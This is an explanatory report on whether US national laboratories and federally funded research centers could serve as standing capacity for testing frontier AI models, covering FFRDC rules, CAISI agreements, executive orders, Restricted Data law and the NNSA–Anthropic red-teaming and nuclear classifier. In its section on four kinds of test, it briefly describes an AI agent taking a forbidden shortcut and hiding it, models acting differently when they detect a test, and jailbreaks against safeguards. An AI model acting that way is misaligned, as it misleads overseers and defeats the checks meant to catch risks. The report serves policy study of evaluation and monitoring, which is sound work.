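# National laboratories and federally funded research centers as standing capacity for testing frontier AI models

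## What are the laboratories and research centers, and what does a model test need?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers and governments run evaluations, which are structured tests of what such a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. Some of these tests concern nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens or attacks on computer networks. In the United States, many of the people who know these subjects best work for the government indirectly. Their employer may be the contractor that runs a national laboratory for the Department of Energy (DOE), or a nonprofit such as MITRE or RAND that runs a research center for a federal agency.

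Nearly all of these institutions are legally federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). They have staff with security clearances, classified buildings and, in some cases, very large computers, so they are obvious candidates to serve as permanent model testers. Whether they would do this well depends first on what kind of institutions they are and what resources a test requires.

### The FFRDC

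An FFRDC is a privately operated organization that does long-term research for a government agency under special contracting rules. The agency, called its sponsor, funds the center, sets its mission and must approve any work it does for others. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 as of February 2026. DOE sponsors 16 and the Department of Defense 10; the other 15 work in fields ranging from cancer research to astronomy. FFRDCs spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, 98.4% of it federal money, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

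The national laboratories began during the Manhattan Project, when the government wanted to control the production of fissionable material and still draw on university scientists and industrial firms. The Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview* describes the solution as a flexible agreement under which the government owned the site and a contractor ran it. The laboratories were meant to be temporary, according to POWER's *From the Manhattan Project to Fusion*, but the new Atomic Energy Commission took them over after the war and kept them running indefinitely.

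Hiring was the other reason for keeping contractors in charge. Gallo writes that many people believed then, as many do now, that the government's inflexibility made it hard to recruit and keep scientists. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors. The name FFRDC replaced "Federal Contract Research Center" in 1967.

An FFRDC differs from an agency in who employs its staff and in what authority they have. They can test and advise, but they cannot license or forbid a product.

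An FFRDC works under different terms from an ordinary contractor. Under the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of the federal purchasing rules, it gets special access to government employees and facilities and to sensitive and proprietary data, including data from the government's suppliers. In return, it must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and not compete with private firms for federal contracts. A sponsoring agreement lasts up to five years, but the sponsor can renew it after a review, and sponsors often do. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

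University laboratories are easy to confuse with FFRDCs because universities run several FFRDCs. A campus laboratory funded by grants has no sponsor in the sense used here and no privileged access. University Affiliated Research Centers are more similar to FFRDCs. Gallo counts 15, all with military sponsors. Like FFRDCs, they have a long-term tie to one agency and access to sensitive information. But each must belong to a university and include education in its mission, and they are freer than FFRDCs to compete for public and private contracts.

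The government sorts FFRDCs into three kinds. The 26 research and development laboratories build and test things, the 10 study and analysis centers produce analysis and advice for policymakers, and the 5 systems engineering and integration centers help agencies specify complex systems and check that they work. The distinction matters for model testing because a center full of policy analysts can design a good study but may have no wet laboratory or supercomputer.

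### The Department of Energy laboratories

The government owns all 17 DOE national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The government itself runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), which is also the only one that is not an FFRDC. Anderson's *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory* presents government operation as an advantage.

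At the other 16, the scientists work for the operating contractor, which may be a university, a nonprofit or a company formed to run the lab. A physicist at Los Alamos, for example, works for Triad National Security, LLC. DOE civil servants supervise daily operations from a field office at each site.

Three laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. DOE's Office of Science oversees ten more, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Other DOE offices oversee the remaining four. The NNSA laboratories are very large, and Sandia and Los Alamos spend more on research than any other FFRDC in the country.

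### MITRE, RAND and three others

MITRE operates six FFRDCs and RAND four. The table takes their sponsors from the *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), current to February 2026, and their research spending from *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026). The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics publishes both. A note in the master list names only three RAND centers, but the fourth, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, has a separate entry in the list.

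| Center | Operator | Sponsor | R&D spending, FY 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia National Laboratories | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (Honeywell) | DOE (NNSA) | 4,668 |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Triad National Security | DOE (NNSA) | 4,077 |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Lawrence Livermore National Security | DOE (NNSA) | 2,180 |
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Defense | 1,504 |
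| Center for Enterprise Modernization | MITRE | Treasury, with Veterans Affairs, Social Security and Commerce | 203 |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | MITRE | Transportation (Federal Aviation Administration) | 201 |
| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | MITRE | Health and Human Services | 188 |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | MITRE | Homeland Security | 162 |
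| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | MITRE | Commerce (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | 30 |
| National Defense Research Institute | RAND | Defense | 79 |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | RAND | Homeland Security | 57 |
| Project Air Force | RAND | Air Force | 55 |
| Arroyo Center | RAND | Army | 46 |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Defense | 1,504 |
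| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | Defense | 157 |
| Systems and Analyses Center | Institute for Defense Analyses | Defense | 248 |
| Center for Communications and Computing | Institute for Defense Analyses | Defense (National Security Agency) | 89 |
| Science and Technology Policy Institute | Institute for Defense Analyses | National Science Foundation | 8 |

RAND's four centers together spend about $236 million, roughly a twentieth of Sandia's total. They are study and analysis centers that mostly produce research reports. MITRE is about ten times larger, but two-thirds of its FFRDC spending goes to one center that does engineering for the Defense Department.

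Both organizations also do work outside their FFRDCs. The ban on competing with private firms applies to the center, not to the parent organization's other units. So knowing that RAND tested a model is not enough to tell whether an FFRDC did the testing, or whether the FFRDC rules on access and conflicts of interest applied.

Of the other three operators, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, which develops and prototypes defense technology. Carnegie Mellon runs the Software Engineering Institute, which works on software and cybersecurity, chiefly for the military. The Institute for Defense Analyses runs three centers. One does defense analysis, one does mathematics and computing for the National Security Agency, and one works on science policy.

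### What a test uses

A tester first needs access to the model. It can use the model over the internet as a customer would, with all safeguards on. The developer can also supply a version with the safeguards off, which answers questions that the public version refuses, or hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that the tester can run it on its own machines. An FFRDC's privileged access covers data belonging to the government and its suppliers, but an unreleased model belongs to a company that may never have sold the sponsor anything. The tester therefore needs the developer's agreement or a law that compels the developer to give access.

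A model test also needs elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and tuning a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task may lack the skill, or the tester may have prompted it badly, given it no way to run code, or stopped it after ten minutes when it needed three hours. A test can therefore confirm that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and weak elicitation tends to make a model look safer than it is.

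Elicitation is a machine-learning skill, separate from subject knowledge. A weapons designer can tell whether an answer about implosion is right, or wrong in a way that would delay a bomb-maker by a year, but may never have set up an AI agent. Good evaluations need machine-learning and subject experts working together, along with programmers who can build test environments and collect clean data.

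Computing costs less for testing a model than for building one, because the tester does not have to train it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new FFRDC for AI. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* estimates that computing for model evaluations would cost millions of dollars a year, compared with tens or hundreds of millions to create an industry-scale model from scratch. The Department of Energy (DOE) already has some of the hardware. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. It also reports that laboratory teams have used such machines to red-team AI models, which means that experts act as adversaries and try to draw harmful output from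 a model. The page still calls the Commerce Department's testing center, now CAISSI, the US AI Safety Institute, so its inventory probably dates from before the center was first renamed in June 2025.

Many tests need no secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists says that much of the work on models' security can be done without classified information, but that testers need clearances for some tasks, such as determining whether a model could leak specific secrets. The questions in such a test may themselves be classified. If they are, the tester cannot enter them into a commercial service and has to run the model on an approved network in an approved room. DOE has computing systems for open, controlled unclassified, and classified data.

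The people in the room need the matching clearance. Most agencies use three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. DOE has its own L and Q clearances, which require roughly the same background checks as Secret and Top Secret, respectively. A Q clearance gives access to the highest levels of Restricted Data, which is nuclear weapons information that the law classifies from the moment it exists. Clearance holders can see particular information only if they also need it for their job.

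Finally, a tester needs authority to report its findings. An FFRDC must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, but a nondisclosure agreement or classification can stop it from telling the developer, another agency or the public. If the terms leave this unclear, a team could find something alarming and spend the weeks before release working out whom it may tell.

### Four kinds of test

These needs depend on the question the test is meant to answer. A capability test measures what the model can do by itself. A tester might put the model on a practice network with known weaknesses and record how far it breaks in. The tester wants the safeguards off for this test, because a refusal would hide the ability.

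An uplift test measures how much the model helps a person. Suppose 100 novices try to plan a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and 30 produce a workable plan. If 45 of another 100 succeed using both the internet and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. This test comes closer than a biology exam to measuring what a government worries about, since a model that scores well on the exam may add little for someone with no laboratory experience. Uplift tests are slow because the tester has to recruit people, assign them to groups at random and have experts grade the results. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the study ends.

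A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past the protections, so it needs the model as the developer plans to release it. A red team might spend 40 hours trying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and count how many harmful requests get a useful answer. A test of the model's own behavior involves no malicious user. The tester could give an AI agent a routine programming job with a forbidden shortcut available, then check the logs to see whether it took the shortcut and whether it disclosed doing so. This kind of test requires little nuclear or biological expertise, but it needs detailed records of the model's actions and people who know how models behave when they detect a test.

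A weapons laboratory's advantage therefore varies across the four, and is clearest in capability tests on classified subjects and much less clear in tests of behavior.

### Standing capacity

Standing capacity means the people, facilities, agreements and test sets that an institution keeps ready between tests, instead of assembling them after an incident. Examples include a cleared team with a signed agreement, a machine approved for the data and a set of unpublished questions. A list of experts who would probably help in an emergency is not enough to meet the definition.

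Standing capacity matters because setting up a new institution takes much longer than the time available for a test. Developers now release frontier models every few weeks, and a test that informs a release has to fit between the model's completion and its launch. According to the Federation of American Scientists, recent FFRDCs took about 18 months to establish after the first announcement. The cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for the Commerce Department took 17, from a notice in April 2013 to a contract in September 2014. At one release every four weeks, some 18 models would come out in those 17 months.

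The best practical argument for using existing laboratories and centers is that they avoid the delay of founding a new institution. Federal purchasing rules list a "quick response capability" among the aims of the long relationship between sponsor and center. But a center that can respond quickly to its sponsor's usual problems still has to negotiate access to a new model, clear any new staff and write the tests. Tests also have to be replaced, because models improve until they all pass, or the questions leak into training data and the scores become meaningless. Standing capacity therefore needs continuous funding, including in months when nothing has gone wrong.

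## Who tests frontier models for the US government now?

At the end of 2026, CAISSI, a small center in the Commerce Department, holds the agreements under which developers show unreleased models to the government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, decides which models are good enough at hacking to call for early government review. The DOE laboratories can join CAISSI's tests as partners. For about a year and a half, DOE was also under a presidential order to build a permanent system for testing models for nuclear risks, but President Trump rescinded the order in June 2026.

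### How DOE came to have a testing role

President Biden gave DOE its first testing duties in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. The Secretary of Energy had to plan tools for testing whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among other dangers. Biden also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency and CAISI's parent, to work with DOE on providing testbeds.

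The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of Commerce then divided this work in a *Memorandum of Understanding*, which officials signed in July and August 2024. DOE would lead classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats, and would also run chemical and biological tests. Commerce would lead unclassified evaluations for a longer list of dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control.

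Commerce also took on negotiating with AI companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments. Companies therefore deal with only one set of officials, but the nuclear testers depend on Commerce to get them models.

The memorandum creates no legal obligations and transfers no money, and each department pays its own costs. When Commerce asks for time on a DOE supercomputer, DOE promises only its "best effort within existing processes", so no computing time is reserved for model tests. Laboratory staff take part at the direction of DOE or NNSA and within the terms of their employers' contracts to run the sites. If a test involves company secrets, the departments' coordinators and lawyers may have to negotiate a further agreement to protect those secrets. The memorandum does not require anyone to keep a team ready between tests.

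In October 2024, Biden asked for something much closer to standing capacity in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). According to the nuclear passage reproduced in a LessWrong comment, DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, had 120 days to "seek to develop the capability" for fast, systematic tests of whether AI models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The system had to handle classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data. NNSA also had to write and maintain automated evaluations, build an interface for human experts to red-team models, and prepare the technical and legal means of moving models quickly and securely to its facilities. The models could be government-owned, company-owned, or open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights.

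The legal preparation may have been the most useful item on that list, since it could have spared NNSA from negotiating anew over each company's model weights. But the 120 days ended in February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce so that specialists from different agencies could test models together. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), DOE joined with ten of its laboratories, including Argonne, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and the three weapons laboratories. The other founding members were the Defense Department (including NSA), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members agreed to lend experts and facilities, develop new evaluations, and conduct joint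 risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The DOE–Commerce memorandum rests on older statutes, so the revocation did not by itself end it. The memorandum runs for five years, to August 2029, unless both departments agree to end it sooner or one withdraws with 30 days' notice. TRAINS also continued under his administration.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put CAISI in the lead on testing frontier models for national security risks, working with agencies that have nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber expertise. It gave DOE a supporting role, listing it among the agencies that should recruit AI researchers for such evaluations.

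### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements, the first of which were with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting on the tests. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). These agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Action Plan and directions from the Secretary of Commerce.

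Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before its public release and continue assessing it afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which capability tests need. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST does not break down the total by subject, so it is a poor guide to how much of the testing was nuclear or biological, or how often DOE scientists took part.

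The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the three companies' models "will be tested" there. NIST's wording is weaker and commits CAISI only to making such tests possible. This part of the agreements matters most to DOE, because the questions used to test models on nuclear topics may be classified.

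Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS taskforce. CAISI gets the model from the developer, and evaluators from across government may then join the tests and give regular feedback. A nuclear specialist at Los Alamos could contribute to a test without DOE making its own deal with the company. The weakness of this route is that it depends on CAISI. If a developer drops its agreement, or CAISI has too few people to organize the test, the specialist has no model to work on.

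Industry has been happy with CAISI in this role. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that it was "the right institutional home within government" for evaluation and convening companies on a voluntary basis.

### The cyber order of June 2026

Four weeks after that announcement, on June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second testing channel that covers only cyber capability. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the process. Trump gave three departments 60 days to set it up: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

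Their first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how capable an AI model is at cyber operations. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials.

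The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing would count as covered. If it would, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before a limited early release, and the public release may be well after that. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

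A window of 30 days favors whoever already has standing capacity, which in this field probably means NSA.

The order mentions neither DOE nor CAISI, although the three departments must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. The DOE laboratories that work on cybersecurity could be included only under a general phrase about coordinating with "other agencies, as appropriate". Omitting the nuclear experts makes some sense, since the benchmark has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But the only formal threshold in the government's process concerns hacking, so a model that was alarmingly good at weapons physics would not cross it.

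The Congressional Research Service points to several gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define "covered" too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new funding and does not make clear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. The Service also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may reasonably question how voluntary the review is.

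The administration finished the framework at about the deadline. A White House official confirmed this on August 3 but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI has some role in the framework, according to a Reuters report that CNA carried in October. It is not publicly known whether the DOE laboratories also have a role.

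### Did DOE's nuclear testing duty survive?

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026, three days after the cyber order. The memorandum, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Its public text does not repeat the nuclear testing task. It mentions DOE several times, mostly in provisions about supplying AI to national security agencies and protecting it from theft and attack. The table compares the parts of the 2024 task with the closest provisions in the new memorandum.

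| NSM-25: what NNSA had to build for nuclear tests | Closest provision in NSPM-11 | DOE's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests | A roadmap for secure computing facilities, including an "AI test range" | Helps the White House write the roadmap |
| Tests using Restricted Data and classified threat information | None in the public text | None |
| Automated evaluations, regularly updated | Standard methods for testing national security AI | None; NSA and the Director of National Intelligence submit them |
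| An interface for red-teaming by human experts | Partnerships to secure companies' AI, which may include joint red-team exercises | One of four lead agencies |
| Technical and legal means of moving models to the test facilities | Exchanges of data and models between agencies, for use in their missions | One of four lead agencies |

NSPM-11 mainly addresses whether the AI that soldiers and intelligence officers use is reliable, secure and under their control. NNSA's task under NSM-25 was to find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon or a radiological device. A model could be reliable, secure and controllable and still give a great deal of that help. NSPM-11 also instructs DOE to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, its program for applying AI to science, but that job is to build and use AI.

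So the public text no longer includes the explicit duty. It may remain in a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" that Trump also ordered, due within 90 days, by early September 2026. Nuclear weapons knowledge would be an obvious subject for it.

NNSA also remains free to test models. NSPM-11 does not change any department's legal authority, and the 2024 memorandum with Commerce still gives DOE the lead on nuclear and radiological evaluations. That agreement predates NSM-25 by two months, so it is hard to read as guidance "associated" with the rescinded document. On the public record, DOE may still test models but is no longer instructed to maintain a permanent system for doing so. Without that instruction, laboratory managers will find the work easier to cut when money is short.

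### CAISSI in late 2026

If DOE's experts mostly reach unreleased models through CAISSI, much of their access depends on how well that center functions, and it had a bad year. It got its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of September 29 announced.

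CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. That would put the British budget at around $80 million. The Arroyo Center, the smallest of RAND's four FFRDCs, spends more than four times CAISI's budget on research alone.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, knew the laboratories and research centers well. He had directed DOE's Office of Science and then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had been interim from the start, and the department expected to name a replacement within weeks. In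 early November the center still had no permanent director, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

The center has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still issued guidance on AI incidents in October. In July, NIST unveiled a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

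Control of the center has shifted toward the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to a report in The Information that CNA relayed on October 12. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Information also reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to the two men because of coordination problems with Commerce. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

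Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought the center might gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Either way, a DOE laboratory that tests models with CAISSI now has a partner with a tiny budget and an acting director.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest body in this field, the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates federal AI policy but does no testing itself. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, and it reports to him and his chief of staff. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the group's four leaders, none of whom comes from DOE or Commerce: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer; and Scott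 Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

The group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The group's members agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's council of science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use applications", and the control and accountability of models. Nuclear weapons are not listed by name, though they could fall under dual use.

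Michael is building a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On November 12 he updated the AI task force on national standards for such reports, and members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical sectors to disclose AI-powered attacks, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Testers could use reports of past incidents to decide what to look for next, but the government would still need someone to run the tests.

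The administration has so far looked to the companies for that. Six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump on September 29 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on December 3, the signatories accepted dates for carrying it out (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should follow by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. The companies hire these auditors themselves. An auditor without cleared staff could check whether a model accesses computer systems it shouldn't, but could not legally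 see the Restricted Data that some nuclear tests require.

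## How are models tested for nuclear weapons knowledge?

Federal law restricts the facts needed for a thorough test of nuclear weapons knowledge to people with clearances, and the same law may apply to what the model writes. An AI company therefore cannot hire outside experts to build the test, as it can hire virologists to write biology questions or hackers to build a practice network. The people who can lawfully judge the answers mostly work for NNSA and its laboratories. Their work with Anthropic, which began in April 2024, is the best-documented case of a government testing a frontier model for nuclear knowledge, although the findings remain secret.

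### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, about producing special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and about using that material to produce energy. The definition excludes anything the government has declassified, so universities can teach reactor physics. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because, unlike most other government secrets, it is classified without an official having to decide to classify it.

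*AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that the rule applies wherever the information comes from. A private company or a student working alone can create Restricted Data. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public information to show how easily someone could design a nuclear weapon on paper. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

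Three years later, DOE sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced this together from interviews and public material. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that revealing certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the argument.

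That argument applies well to language models, since much of their work is combining scattered public facts. A company could check every sentence of an output against public sources and still not know whether the whole was Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson think that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if every fact came from the open internet.

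A bad output would not by itself make the developer a criminal, because the Act's penalties require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that others will use the data to do so. But the judge in the *Progressive* case largely assumed "reason to believe" once he thought the information could do harm. Zhang and Henderson add that AI companies have often warned in public that their models might create nuclear risks, which would make it easier to argue that they knew. This gives a cautious company an awkward incentive to say less. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law, which might include a company about to release a model. All of this is reasoning by analogy from one preliminary ruling that doesn't bind other courts, so a developer's legal exposure is uncertain.

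### Why a developer cannot write the whole test

An engineer without a clearance who asks a model about weapons design can't tell whether the answer is correct or whether it contains classified information, because checking some of the claims would take secret knowledge. A weapons designer might recognize both immediately but couldn't explain much to the engineer, since confirming a classified claim would reveal a secret to someone who isn't allowed to know it.

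Even if the company's staff managed to write a complete set of questions with correct answers, the answer key would contain Restricted Data, and they would have no lawful place to keep it.

Developers can measure how well a model does at published nuclear physics and whether it refuses obvious requests for help with a weapon. A model that fails graduate physics exams probably can't design a bomb, but models increasingly pass these exams, and passing doesn't show whether a model could design one. That also depends on steps where only secret knowledge separates a correct answer from a plausible one, and only the government can grade a model's answers on those steps.

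Zhang and Henderson write that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, could subpoena a developer to evaluate a model they suspected of disclosing nuclear secrets. NNSA and Anthropic instead worked together voluntarily.

### Red-teaming in a Top Secret environment

NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic supplied the model and prepared it for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. The tests ran in a Top Secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before. In a later announcement about an event for laboratory scientists, Anthropic said that DOE's national laboratories had also taken part, and that the evaluation covered how language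 models might help address nuclear risks as well as add to them.

NNSA staff played the adversary, questioning Claude to see whether someone could misuse it, for example to develop a weapon. Bringing the model into a secure environment avoids most of the difficulties above, because cleared experts can judge the replies without explaining their judgments to the company.

It isn't clear whether the testers could use Restricted Data, though, because a system approved for Top Secret information isn't automatically approved for it. NNSA has since authorized its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, also with Amazon, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. An NNSA spokesperson called it the first cloud with agency-wide authorization for that kind of data. The 2024 testers may have used another approved system, or they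 may have kept Restricted Data out of their prompts, which would have made the test much less thorough. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said publicly which they did.

The timing also limits what the pilot shows about testing before release. Axios reported in November 2024 that the program would run until the following February so that NNSA could red-team Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had introduced that model in June, so the public had already been using it for months. This was a reasonable way to learn how to run such tests, but it couldn't have informed the decision to release the model.

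The partnership started before the government had set up its present channels. NNSA began work in April 2024. The AI Safety Institute signed its agreement with Anthropic that August, the same month DOE and Commerce finished signing the memorandum that gave Commerce the job of negotiating access. A willing developer can evidently deal with the weapons agency directly, which helps if the Commerce center is short of staff or money.

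Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found, because of the sensitivity of the tests. It said it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. Outsiders don't know how many questions the red team asked, whether it had a version of Claude without safeguards, or how much effort it put into elicitation. Both models stayed on sale, which suggests that NNSA found nothing it regarded as an emergency, but this is weak evidence of safety.

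This partnership survived the change of president, and its most concrete product came out seven months into Trump's term. Axios had wondered at the time whether such partnerships would last.

### From risk indicators to a filter

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how, after a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, an AI system that automatically sorts conversations into categories. It is designed to flag conversations that seem aimed at developing a nuclear weapon, without flagging those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

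NNSA first used its red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that separate a worrying conversation from a harmless one. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team, so the company could make use of NNSA's secret expertise. An indicator can describe a suspicious conversation without containing the answer the user is after.

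Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff then turned the list into a classifier. Testing it was harder, because NNSA couldn't show the company its classified material and Anthropic didn't want to give its users' conversations to a nuclear weapons agency, so they used synthetic prompts. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate test cases, some concerning and some benign. A company spokesperson said there were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

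Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two organizations repeated the cycle. In August 2025, 16 months after the first red-teaming, Anthropic announced that the classifier was monitoring some of Claude's traffic.

The NNSA experts therefore never had to reveal the secrets behind their list, and the company never had to share its customers' data. But the classifier can only be as good as the knowledge NNSA was able to put in a shareable list. If the most telling sign of a serious weapons effort is secret, the classifier probably doesn't check for it. Only someone with access to both the list and the secrets behind it could judge how much NNSA left out.

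The classifier also has a narrower purpose than the red-teaming did. It estimates whether a user's conversation is worrying, but doesn't measure how much Claude knows. All the performance figures Anthropic has published from the partnership are for the classifier.

### How good is the filter?

Anthropic reports that in a preliminary test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and none of the harmless ones, and that 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Most news coverage, including Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), used the 96.2% figure, but it is the least useful of the three results because it depends on the mix of prompts. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so a filter that never flagged anything would be more than 99% accurate in practice.

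The significance of zero false alarms depends on how many harmless prompts were in the test. Anthropic's account does not include that number, but the published percentages allow a rough estimate. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses, its only errors, made up 3.8% of the whole set. Harmful prompts were therefore about 73% of the total (3.8/5.2). If the set had just over 300 prompts, only 80 to 90 were harmless. For example, a set of 316 would fit well, with 231 harmful prompts, 12 of them missed, and 85 harmless ones.

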